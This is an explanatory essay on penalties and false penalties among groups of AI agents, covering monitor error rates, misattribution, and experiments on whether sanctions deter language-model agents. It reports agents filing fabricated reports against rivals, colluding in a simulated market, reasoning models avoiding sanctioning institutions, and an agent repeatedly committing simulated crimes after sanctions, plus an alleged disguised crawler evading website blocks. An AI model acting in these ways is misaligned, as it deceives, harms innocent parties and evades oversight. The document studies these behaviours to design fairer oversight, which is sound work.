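# Proportional sanctions and recovery from false sanctions in groups of AI agents

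## What sanctions among AI agents are and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps, taking actions such as reading a web page, writing to another agent or placing an order. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. When many agents interact, some break the rules of the place they share, and the other agents, or whoever runs the place, respond with sanctions. A sanction, or penalty, is a loss or restriction imposed on an agent because someone or something has judged that it broke a rule. A false sanction is one imposed on an agent that did not commit the violation. A scheme that catches most violators will nearly always produce some false sanctions.

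Groups of AI agents differ in what they do and in who governs them. In an agent marketplace, agents buy, sell and compare goods for their operators. In a debating panel, several agents argue over a question before they vote on an answer. In a shared knowledge base, agents propose entries and review each other's proposals; *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) provides a full set of rules for one. Agents from several organisations may also work on one platform, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts such deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. One organisation may govern all of them, several may join a shared environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The type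 of governance largely determines who can penalise whom. A company can switch off its own agent at any time. To penalise another organisation's agent on a shared platform, it depends on the agreed procedure, and on public infrastructure it can often do little more than refuse to deal with that agent.

### Kinds of sanction and who imposes them

The mildest sanction is a warning, followed by a cut to the agent's reputation score, a number that summarises its past conduct and determines how much others trust or use it. In Johnson's knowledge base, a sanction lowers this score, which reduces the weight of the agent's votes and may remove its right to review. A fine takes money or credit, and slashing takes from a stake, which is collateral that the agent or its operator deposited beforehand. A rate limit caps how often the agent may act, a suspension excludes it temporarily, and exclusion is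 permanent.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adds restrictions on what an agent can do while it stays in the group, such as closing a communication channel, cutting off shared memory or revoking a tool. It also describes a "soft" exclusion, in which the agent keeps running but interacts with only a limited set of counterparties under closer scrutiny. Johnson arranges warning, rate limit, suspension and ban as an escalation ladder, modelled on the graduated sanctions that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described in communities that share a resource. Nothing in Johnson's simulation of 100 agents triggered the ladder, so it remains untested.

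Peers can impose some of these penalties themselves. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let competing agents report one another, and under their simplest rule a single report removed the target and set all its later rewards to zero. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a gentler sanction, in which each counterparty narrows an agent's standing in proportion to a verified breach and restores that standing after the agent has remedied the harm. The proposal is modeled on the case of Cephu, a hunter whose whole band, including its lowest-status members, sanctioned him in everyday dealings until he rejoined the band.

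More often, a central host decides. Amazon stopped its customers from using Muse, Meta's agent, after Meta refused requests to remove it from the store, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Such a block is a sanction if the host is enforcing a rule that the agent broke, but not if the host simply does not want the agent there. Outsiders often cannot tell which is the case.

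Fixed code can enforce sanctions in place of a host. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) presents a small programming language for doing this. In its example, an agent named alice has three seconds to meet an obligation. If alice misses the deadline and has no emergency on record, the program creates a fine, which a second agent, bob, must collect within two seconds or be removed from the system. The emergency exception protects alice from one kind of false sanction, but bob has no such exception and could be expelled because of a slow connection.

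Code can also prevent a violation by making it impossible, which involves no penalty. Humans usually come in last. In Johnson's protocol, a person looks at a disputed entry only after a vote and an arbitrator have failed to settle it.

### From act to review

Sanctioning starts when a monitor flags an agent's act as a possible violation. The monitor may be a program, a second model, another agent that reports the act, or a human reviewer. Someone then has to attribute the act to a particular agent, decide whether it broke a rule and how badly, and carry out the penalty. Someone may review the case later, on appeal or in a routine check. An error in an early step carries through to the penalty unless someone catches it later.

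Researchers on normative multi-agent systems, who study software agents under explicit obligations and prohibitions, classified sanctions and modeled the sanctioning process well before agents ran on language models. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (2016) defines a sanction as any negative or positive reaction to a violation or to compliance, so rewards count too. In its process model, as Yan and colleagues describe it, a detector notices acts that a norm covers, and an evaluator compares them with the norms and past cases and chooses a response. An executor applies the response, a controller monitors whether it worked, and a legislator revises the rules. The model holds up well, but it has no separate step for identifying the responsible agent, and no role checks whether the sanction fell on the right one.

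Two probabilities describe how good a monitor is over a period such as a week. The detection rate, q₁, is the probability that the monitor flags an agent that breaks the rule. The false positive rate, q₀, is the probability that it flags an agent that keeps the rule. If every flag led to a penalty of F, an agent would expect to lose q₁F by breaking the rule and q₀F by keeping it. Only the difference, (q₁ − q₀)F, gives the agent a reason to comply, and q₁ − q₀ is called the detection gap.

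Take a marketplace of 1,000 agents in which 20 break a certain rule in a given week. Suppose the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average the week then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Kept the rule | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The monitor classifies 949 of 1,000 agents correctly, but most of the agents it flags have done nothing wrong. A flag is not yet a sanction, so what happens to these 49 innocent agents depends on the later steps.

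Published error rates cover different periods, so comparing them takes some care. Ye and Steinhardt count over a run of 15 rounds. They call an agent a violator if it broke a norm at least once, and their false positive rate is the share of compliant agents that the mechanism has removed so far. The marketplace's 5% is a weekly rate, and it would be much higher if measured over 15 weeks. If the errors were independent from week to week, 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of the agents that kept the rule throughout would have been falsely flagged at least once.

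### Five kinds of false sanction

The most obvious error is to penalise an agent that committed no violation. Parvez (2026) explains in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that websites try to keep out scrapers, programs that copy their content in bulk, but sometimes misidentify ordinary AI agents as scrapers. People face the same problem on social platforms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's automated moderation has mistakenly deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that users can often appeal only through more AI.

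In the second kind, there was a fault, but *another agent committed it*. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a team of agents looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. A piece of code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Anyone who looked only at that answer might blame the agent that delivered it, or the code.

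Automated methods for finding the responsible agent are still weak. Guo and colleagues' method named the right agent 66.8% of the time on average across 1,228 failed runs in five sets, ranging from 58.6% to 84.0%, and beat the seven methods they compared it with. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, reached 71.2% on one part of a standard benchmark and 63.8% on the other. They also illustrate a typical mistake, in which a model reading the raw log picks the step where the error became visible instead of the previous step, where it began.

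A host that fined whichever agent these methods named would therefore fine the wrong one about a third of the time. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks cover honest mistakes within a single system, not rule-breaking between rivals. The methods may well be less accurate for a real host, because the diagnosing model in the benchmarks is given a record of the whole run, and a host whose agents belong to different companies will often have less.

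Misattribution can also happen between companies. In August 2025, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues at the network company Cloudflare accused the answer engine Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get past websites' blocks. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from the browser service BrowserBase, through which it said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If Perplexity is right, the delisting was a false sanction of this second kind.

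A third error is to *read a malfunction as intent*. An agent with a software bug may submit the same entry to a knowledge base over and over, and a spam monitor will flag it. Johnson suggests telling malfunction from sabotage by the pattern of errors. Random failures point to a fault, while a steady bias that tracks the quality of the entries, such as voting down good ones, points to sabotage. This seems a reasonable first test, although a bug can produce systematic errors and a careful saboteur can add random ones. The penalty is false if the rule forbids only deliberate spam. If the rule forbids flooding the queue for any reason, the buggy agent did break it, and the only possible complaint is that the penalty was too harsh.

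Sometimes the facts are clear but the decision-maker *misreads the rule*. eBay's user agreement bars agents that place orders without human review. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, describes a person who used Muse to compile a daily list of watches for sale on eBay. After some weeks, the agent reported that eBay had blocked it. Compiling a list is not placing an order, so a block under that clause would be a misreading. eBay would not comment on whether it had recently introduced new limits, and it may have had other grounds for the block.

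Sanctions based on a crude stand-in for a rule can also punish agents that have done nothing wrong. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment on simulated pricing agents in which the penalty against collusion applied whenever an agent's price rose above the market average. The penalty sharply reduced collusion, but in a real market it would also fall on an honest seller whose prices were above average because its costs were higher.

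Finally, someone may have *fabricated the report*. Half of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations were "bad", in one version because the researchers had trained them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the setting. When these agents competed for users' votes, as marketers on social media or as rival chatbots, they filed false reports against competitors, and the simplest mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In a third setting, a shared fishery, the same agents reported mostly accurately. Overfishing by others left them with fewer fish, so they benefited from naming the real offenders. Agents without this training that the researchers simply told to win by any means filed false reports in the fishery too.

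Sanctions can also go wrong when an organisation that makes false reports controls how they are judged. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town shared by agents from three organisations, one of which hosted the system and checked the evidence. When the host organisation cheated, it upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. When every organisation instead verified a signed record for itself, the same cheating produced no false convictions in ten runs. These results call for some caution because two of the authors designed the protocol behind the signed record, although the studies were registered in advance and the code and data are public.

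Human marketplaces have this problem too. *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which Amazon blocked a seller's account after two weeks of fake orders and counterfeit complaints.

A more accurate monitor mostly helps with the first kind of error. Testing a monitor on a set of harmless and harmful acts shows little about how often it blames the wrong agent, and nothing about how it handles forged complaints. The false positive rate from such a test is therefore best read as a lower bound on the rate of false sanctions that innocent agents will face.

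### What a penalty is for

A proportional penalty fits the seriousness of the violation and is no larger than its purpose requires. The second requirement means nothing until someone has decided what the purpose is. Johnson wants sanctions among agents to deter violations, contain harm, alert the operator when something needs attention, and keep the reputation system sound. The first three purposes lead to quite different penalties for the same act.

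Suppose an agent in the 1,000-agent marketplace posts the same listing 200 times and crowds out other sellers. Deterrence makes violations unattractive through the prospect of a penalty. The right penalty depends on the detection gap and on what the agent or its operator gains by flooding the page, and it works only if somebody foresees it and cares. Containment limits the harm the agent can do, whether or not it responds to penalties. A cap of five listings a day does this regardless of the gain. The cap should last as long as the danger does, perhaps an hour if the operator fixes a bug and indefinitely if nobody does. If the aim is to send the operator a signal, a message with the log attached may be enough, and a fine adds something only if the operator ignores messages.

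The purpose of a sanction also affects how much harm a mistake does. A needless message takes a few minutes of an operator's time, whereas a fine large enough to deter hurts an innocent agent as much as a guilty one. Containment falls in between, and a host can justify it without finding anyone guilty. Johnson's protocol, for example, quarantines agents that seem to be broken, reducing the weight of their votes and sending their contributions to a slow queue. The quarantine is temporary and does not count as a violation, but an agent that nobody repairs within the time limit moves to the ordinary ladder of sanctions.

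### How agents differ from people

Most of what is known about punishment comes from people, and several of the conditions that make it work among people are missing among AI agents. Many agents keep no memory from one session to the next, so, as Johnson points out, an agent may start a new round unaware that the group sanctioned it in the last one. Memory can be short even within a run, as it was for Ye and Steinhardt's agents, which saw only their five most recent rounds. Hyland-Wood and colleagues add that agents do not fear punishment and act from a prompt and a profile. In their simulated town, sanctioned agents did not change their behavior. The platform's access controls therefore have to enforce any restriction on an agent that does not remember being sanctioned, because the agent will not restrain itself.

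Agents that share an underlying model also tend to err together. Johnson makes this point about reviewers, whose agreement means less when they are near-copies of each other, but it applies equally to the agents under review. In the marketplace, 49 of the 980 compliant agents receive a false flag each week. If these errors were independent, the chance that a given compliant agent was flagged three weeks running would be 0.05³, and we would expect about 0.12 such cases among the 980. But if the 49 are copies of one model whose phrasing triggers the monitor, the same 49 are flagged every week, and by the third week they all look like repeat offenders. The false positive rate is 5% in both cases, but a host that treats three flags as strong evidence would be right only if the errors were independent.

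An AI agent's identity can be easy to replace. A person who loses a licence cannot easily become someone else, but a developer can change a sanctioned model slightly and release it under a new name with a clean record, as Idowu and colleagues warn. It is also not obvious when two agents are the same one. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, note that an agent's competence can be copied without its account or history, and that identity, memory, ownership and the right to payment, which come together in a person, can be assigned separately. Their simulation copied the same skills under three sets of rules, with an identical technical record each time. Under the first, the copy was a new supplier. Under the second, it was licensed capacity with no standing of its own. Under the third, it was a successor that took over its source's commitments but not its balance.

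If a host suspends an agent and a copy of it appears the next day, the host can't tell from inspecting the software whether the suspension covers the copy, so it needs a rule. As a partial solution, Johnson gives every newcomer the minimum voting weight and no right to review until it has built a record. This makes a new identity less useful, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers.

Lastly, an agent doesn't own or lose anything in the ordinary sense, so a fine, a slashed stake or a week without trade falls on its operator, who may have had no part in the act. Idowu and colleagues see a risk of unfairly penalising organisations for behaviour that emerged among agents without anyone programming it. But the operator is also the one who can remember a sanction, repair the agent and contest a mistake. Johnson's protocol notifies operators only at the higher levels of escalation, and otherwise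 they have to look up their agents' standing themselves. If an agent retains nothing between sessions, a false warning could go unanswered because no one capable of objecting has seen it.

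## Whether penalties change what agents do

If agents ignore penalties, sanctions do not reduce violations, but false ones still harm innocent agents and their operators. A designer therefore needs to find out whether agents respond to penalties before deciding how large the penalties should be. Experiments with language-model agents have produced mixed results. Fines were associated with much less collusion in a simulated market, but in a simulated town, one agent received nearly all the sanctions and kept offending.

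### Where penalties seemed to work

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that penalties can work. The researchers simulated a Cournot market, in which firms decide how much to produce and prices depend on the total. Two firms, each run by a language model told to maximise long-run profit, made the same two products. Such firms can collude without communicating if each takes one product and leaves the other to its rival. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The score depended on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with a benchmark in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. For example, specialisation more than 150% above the benchmark was enough for a 4.

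The researchers ran this market under three regimes: no rules, a written notice in each prompt prohibiting collusion, and enforced penalties. In the third, a program monitored the public market data and issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit and, rarely, suspensions. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two models, for a total of six configurations and 90 runs per regime.

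With no rules, the mean score was 3.1 and half the runs ended in severe collusion. The written prohibition barely changed either figure (3.0 and 44.4%). Enforced penalties lowered the mean to 1.8 and severe collusion to 5.6% of runs, and the mean fell in all six configurations. The effect of the prohibition varied by model. Grok-4 Fast colluded less when the prohibition was in its prompt (3.2 without it, 2.4 with it), but GPT-5 Mini colluded more (2.9 without it, 3.6 with it).

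The threat of a penalty did not stop most firms from breaking the rules. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs had none of these. Each firm could see the other's status, and firms seem to have adjusted after they were penalised or saw a rival penalised.

The fines' contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. In every round, the enforcement program also sent each firm a notice with its current status, any penalty it was paying and advice to recover by diversifying across products. No group of firms received these notices without the fines, so the advice may have caused part of the improvement. The program also triggered penalties using the same two measures, specialisation and concentration, that went into the collusion score. A firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would therefore appear to collude less. To qualify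 for relief, a firm needed its market's concentration index (the sum of the squared market shares) to be at most 0.65, which in a two-firm market still allows one firm about 77% of a product's sales. Total profits fell by 16% compared with the ungoverned market, which is consistent with less collusion, but the fines account for some of the fall.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, report what looks like an even larger effect. They used a public goods game in which five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, although the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16% of cases when left alone and in 100% when a manager could punish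 or reward them.

Talk between the agents, rather than punishment, accounts for most of that jump. The managed agents could talk to each other, and Grok had reached 95% with talk and no manager. Qwen Plus contributed nothing without talk or a manager. Talk alone raised its rate to 62%, and adding a manager gave between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group chose the manager.

A fairer comparison comes from groups that mixed five model families and could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99% to 100% of decisions. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in each of the five mixes that contained Qwen, and half a point lower in the mix without it. So the manager seemed to matter when the group included a habitual free-rider. The evidence is thin, though, because Seyedin and colleagues ran each unmanaged mix only twice,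 counted contributing even a single token as cooperation, and let the manager hand out rewards as well as punishments.

In another set of runs, one model managed four workers from a different family. The Qwen workers contributed in 91% to 95% of cases, yet the results show no manager spending anything on punishment or reward. The workers knew from their prompt that a manager could punish or reward them, which may have been enough to make them contribute. They may also have been following the manager's example.

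### Where sanctioned agents carried on

The clearest failure of penalties comes from CoordX World, the simulated town in which Hyland-Wood and colleagues later tested a cheating host. In the two studies relevant here, one honest program judged every report. Ten agents, all running the same non-reasoning version of Grok, each took a turn every simulated hour. They could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. An agent that intimidated another gained 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay for work, but it lost 210 points if the intimidation was reported and proven.

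Study 2 ran each condition five times, for three simulated days. There were 191 crimes without enforcement, 267 with sanctions when proof depended on witnesses, and 260 with sanctions when a signed record settled every valid report. Enforcement appeared to increase crime, but the study barely tested it. Agents had to walk to the police station to file a report and seldom did, so the two sanction conditions produced only 28 sanctions in total.

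The totals also combine two opposite trends. An agent called Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed most of the crimes. Its count rose from 152 without enforcement to 249 with witnesses and 251 with the signed record. Crimes by the other nine agents fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 with witnesses and 9 with the signed record. The other agents may have responded to enforcement while Anchor did not, but the differences may also be chance, because runs under identical rules ranged from 2 crimes to 123.

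In Study 3, agents could report crimes from anywhere, which gave sanctions a better chance of changing behavior. Each condition again had five runs, this time lasting two days each, and agents reported about a third of the crimes. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 18 of 21 sanctions when proof depended on witnesses, and after 31 of 36 with the signed record. The median time to the next crime was one simulated hour in both conditions. Seven of the eight sanctions without a later crime came in the last two hours of a run, when the agent had little time left to offend again.

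Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. It committed 233 crimes in 480 simulated hours, or about one every two hours. The median gap of one hour after a sanction therefore shows no sign of a pause. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the witness condition and 11 with the signed record. Greater certainty of proof may have deterred them, but the difference could also come from what the agents were told. The researchers told agents in the signed-record condition that a reported crime "is always proven" and told those in the witness condition only that it may be.

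It is unclear how far these findings generalise, because the studies used one model and the result on repeat offending depends almost entirely on one agent that was instructed to seek conflict. The authors' stake in the signed record is another reason for caution, since they conclude in favour of using it to block crimes in advance, though they report every run.

The penalty was also too small to deter intimidation at the rate agents reported it. By the authors' rough estimate, an intimidation that gained 80 points carried an expected loss of about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, so an agent that weighed gains and losses perfectly would have kept offending too. With certain proof, the expected loss would have exceeded the gain if agents had reported more than 38% of intimidations (80/210), not far above the third they reported.

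A result from Study 2 suggests that a somewhat larger fine would not have stopped Anchor. In some runs, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, so gaining it no longer benefited the offender. Crime was lower without these effects in three of the six matched pairs of runs and higher in the other three. If agents offend as often when they have nothing to gain, larger penalties will probably not change much either.

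### When punishment makes a group worse off

Among people, the chance to punish free-riders tends to raise contributions to a common pool. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this with a game played by six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each of four players receives 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token put in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each player. In one version, a player can then pay one token to take three away from another player. In Teo's human comparison data, this option raised the final-round contribution from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. Among the agents, it lowered contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

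This is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks. Teo prints the prompts, and the contribution prompt never mentions punishment. At most, an agent could have noticed that it had earned less than expected. The agents also often punished the wrong players. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, those that contributed more received more punishment, so an agent responding to penalties would have learned to contribute less. That does not explain every case, because contributions fell most at 3 billion parameters, where the agents did not single out high contributors. At 32 billion parameters, where the agents mostly punished those who gave little, contributions fell by only half a token. The results at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters suggest that false sanctions on compliant agents may reduce contributions as well as waste money.

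Models that reason at length may be harder to bring under a sanctioning scheme. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested models in public goods games with costly sanctions. Conventional models sustained contribution rates of 69% to 94%, and reasoning models only 27% to 63%, according to Ng and Shen's summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). Hyland-Wood and colleagues add that the reasoning models often avoided the sanctioning institution. A scheme that agents can leave without penalty will have trouble keeping those most inclined to free-ride.

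Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules in a market where 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one good and needed the other two, and it could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51 onwards the researchers added agents that always cheated, and there were 16 of these by round 151. The table shows the average honest agent's total utility over the rounds under five of the eight sets of rules.

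| Rules | Rounds 1–50, before the added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Regulator with escalating fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Court that fines cheats after a complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish each other | 189 | 685 |

The mediator prevented cheating on any trade that both sides handed to it. Under the two lowest-ranked institutions, honest agents were worse off than with no institution.

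These figures are weak evidence about deterrence, because the researchers had hard-coded the added cheats to always cheat, and no penalty could have changed their behaviour. The regulator did better than communication alone mainly after the cheats arrived. My best guess is that this was due to its suspensions, which kept a cheat out of the market for three rounds without needing to change its behaviour.

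The markets with a court and with costly sanctions were already lagging by 35% and 41% over the first 50 rounds, well before any cheats appeared. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents that left punishment to others or found complaints too expensive to file. That can explain only part of the gap, because a market in which nobody used the court should have done about as well as one without a court. Each set of rules was run only once, so chance may also explain some of it. Even so, the results are a reason for designers to measure how much a scheme harms honest agents as well as how many violations it stops.

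### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in what the agents knew about the penalty. In every round, the firms in the Cournot market saw their penalty rate, the total they had paid and how they could recover from the penalty. Seyedin and colleagues' workers knew that a manager could punish them. Teo's players, judging by the printed prompts, chose their contributions without knowing that they could be punished. Such knowledge may affect behaviour. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated crime fell in single decisions when agents perceived the punishment as more severe.

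*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does not establish whether agents learn from penalties that nobody explains to them. In its simulation, ten agents harvest a shared, renewable stock. They can punish each other, but they have to infer the payoffs from experience. Cooperation collapsed faster when the researchers switched punishment off partway through, but they tested this only with simple rule-based agents, which copy whoever is doing well. The language-model agents could always punish, so it is unknown how they would have behaved without punishment.

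Anchor could read its sanctions, but knowing about them did not help. The agent's goal seems to matter more here. A firm instructed to maximise profit has a reason to avoid a fine on profit. Anchor was instructed to seek conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. A persona does not always have this much influence, though. Gupta and colleagues gave some agents selfish starting beliefs and others altruistic ones. When the stock grew quickly, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups survived, and the mix of starting beliefs explained only 2%. Those beliefs were single sentences, much less detailed than a full character profile.

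Memory is a less convincing explanation for the split, because the agents in both the market and the town had some. Memory could still matter a lot in deployment. The Cournot firms kept written plans between rounds and received a new notice each round. An agent that starts every job with an empty context has no such plans or notices unless the platform supplies its record. None of these experiments compared the same agents with and without memory of a sanction.

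Finally, the penalty in the experiments came out of the agent's own balance within the game. In a real marketplace it comes out of the operator's account, and an agent that orders office supplies may have nothing in its prompt about fines. Any deterrent effect then depends on the operator, who may rewrite the prompt, change the model or do nothing. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that contracts, liability and regulation still apply to the organisations that run agents, but none of the experiments here tested whether charging an operator changes what its agent does.

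### A short pre-test

Since the answer depends so much on the model, the prompt and the size of the penalty, a designer should test the agents that will actually take part. Each agent should have its real prompt, tools and memory, in a copy of the environment where nothing it does has consequences outside. The test needs a violation with a known gain that the agents commit fairly often when nobody stops them. Four versions are enough to start with:

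- no enforcement
- a notice that states the rule, the monitoring and how to comply, with no penalty attached
- the same notice with a penalty whose expected cost is clearly larger than the gain, after allowing for missed violations
- the same notice and penalty, but with a new session after the first sanction and no reminder

About 50 runs with the penalty and 50 without are enough to detect a large effect. If agents break the rule in 20 of 50 runs without the penalty and 8 of 50 with it, the difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 17 points. Five runs of each would be far too few. It is better to count runs with a violation than total violations, and to look at each agent separately, because one Anchor can account for most of the total.

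| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Violations fall only when the penalty is added | Deter: the agents respond, and the size of the penalty is worth working out |
| Violations fall just as far with the notice alone | State the rule clearly and keep penalties light, since a heavier one mostly adds to the harm of mistakes |
| The penalty works until the session restarts | Put the agent's record into each new session, or charge the operator |
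| The penalty makes no clear difference | Contain: block the action, cap it or remove the tool |

Containment prevented Anchor's crimes where sanctions had failed. In Study 2, when the system refused every call to a crime tool, it blocked 37 attempts, 36 of them Anchor's, and no crime took place. Blocking also has to cover alternative crimes. In one run of an earlier study, the agents reached a fixed limit on intimidation and switched to punching.

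If the penalty makes no difference, the test is also worth repeating with a changed prompt. If, for example, removing a line that asks for confrontation stops the violations, then the operator can fix the problem, and charging the operator makes more sense than fining an agent that doesn't respond to fines. This works only if operators read their notices and act on them. Before charging the operator, a host can easily check this by sending them a log of the violation and seeing whether the agent is still doing it a week later.

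## How much evidence a penalty needs

Before penalising a flagged agent, a host must decide how sure it needs to be that the agent broke the rule. The monitor's accuracy isn't enough to settle this, because even a good monitor can flag more innocent agents than guilty ones.

### What a flag is worth

In the marketplace of 1,000 agents, 20 break a certain rule each week. Suppose the host improves its monitor so that it flags 95% of them instead of 90%, while the false positive rate stays at 5%. The monitor now flags 19 violators and 49 innocent agents, so the probability that a flagged agent is guilty is 19/68, or 28%, up from 27%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise the probability much more, to 42%, because innocent agents outnumber violators by 49 to 1.

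By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that an agent is guilty by q₁/q₀, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Here that ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so one flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 19:49. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the agent, the odds rise to 361:49, a probability of 88%. A third such flag raises them to 6,859:49, or 99%. The table shows an average week if the host sanctions only agents that every check has flagged.

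| Independent checks | Violators sanctioned | Innocent agents sanctioned | Probability that a sanctioned agent is guilty | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 28% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 2.5 | 88% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 17.1 | 0.1 | 99% | 0.86 |

The second check removes 95% of the false sanctions and lets about one more violator escape each week. It doesn't weaken deterrence, because it lowers the probability of a sanction by 4.75 percentage points for violators and innocent agents alike. The gap between the two probabilities stays at 0.90 and narrows only when a third check is added.

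This assumes that the second check errs independently of the first, which is rarely true of two copies of one model. Suppose the second check is a copy reading the same log, and it repeats 60% of the first one's false flags. Even if it confirms every correct flag, 29 of the 49 innocent agents remain under suspicion, and the probability of guilt rises only from 28% to 39%. The value of a second check therefore depends on how often it repeats the first one's false flags, which a host can measure by running both checks on cases in which it knows that nobody broke a rule.

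Large panels have the same weakness. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents share a memory and review its entries. If somebody disputes an entry, up to 31 reviewers judge it, and 12 rejections remove it. In the paper's simulations, an honest reviewer wrongly rejects a harmless entry 10% of the time. The chance that at least 12 of 31 such reviewers reject the same harmless entry is about 1 in 44,000 if they err independently, but 1 in 10 if they always err together. Correlated errors in the simulations raised the risk of both removing harmless entries and accepting poisoned ones, and *PerMIT* recommends drawing reviewers from different models and users.

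A second check helps more if it uses different evidence from the first. If the first monitor judges the wording of a listing, the second could count postings in the server log. Similarly, a confession adds little evidence if the agent tends to accept blame regardless of who was at fault.

### The threshold for a sanction

How high the probability of guilt has to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C₀ be the cost of sanctioning an innocent agent and C₁ the cost of letting a violation pass. If the agent is guilty with probability p, sanctioning it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₀, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pC₁. The host should therefore sanction only if

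p > C₀/(C₀ + C₁).

If a false sanction and a missed violation are equally harmful, the threshold for a penalty is a 50% probability that the agent broke the rule. If a false sanction is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%. Two independent flags in the marketplace put the probability just below that.

C₁ should count only the harm that the sanction would have prevented, including future violations by agents that see the rule go unenforced. This matters for agents like Anchor, which kept offending after it was sanctioned. If a fine changes nobody's behaviour, C₁ is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no amount of evidence justifies the fine. Blocking the same agent's access to a tool prevents harm, so it can have a low threshold.

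Measures differ in cost, so a host can act on weak evidence if it chooses a mild one. The amounts below are invented, but their proportions are plausible for a marketplace.

| Measure | Cost if the agent is innocent (C₀) | Harm prevented if it is guilty (C₁) | Threshold | Independent flags needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator for an explanation | $1 | $10 | 9% | 1 |
| Hold one listing for a day | $10 | $40 | 20% | 1 |
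| Suspend the agent for a week | $300 | $100 | 75% | 2 |
| Exclude the agent permanently | $10,000 | $500 | 95% | 3 |

PerMIT's dispute procedure works in a similar way. A single rejection stops a shared entry from gaining trusted status and marks it as disputed, but users can still retrieve the entry and use it after checking it themselves. Only the panel can remove it. A good appeal procedure would also lower the amount of evidence needed for the heavier measures, since a mistake harms the agent less if the host soon reverses it.

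### How people punish when they are unsure

People do not seem to follow the formula above when deciding whether to punish. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe ran a laboratory game in which some participants could take from others, and a third party decided on uncertain evidence whether to punish them for it. The quality of the evidence affected the decision to punish, but the size of the sanction and the size of the harm did not. This is closer to the law, which applies the same standard of proof whatever the sentence, than to the formula. A host that relies on human reviewers should therefore write down a separate evidence threshold for each measure, because reviewers may otherwise require as much proof for a warning as for a ban.

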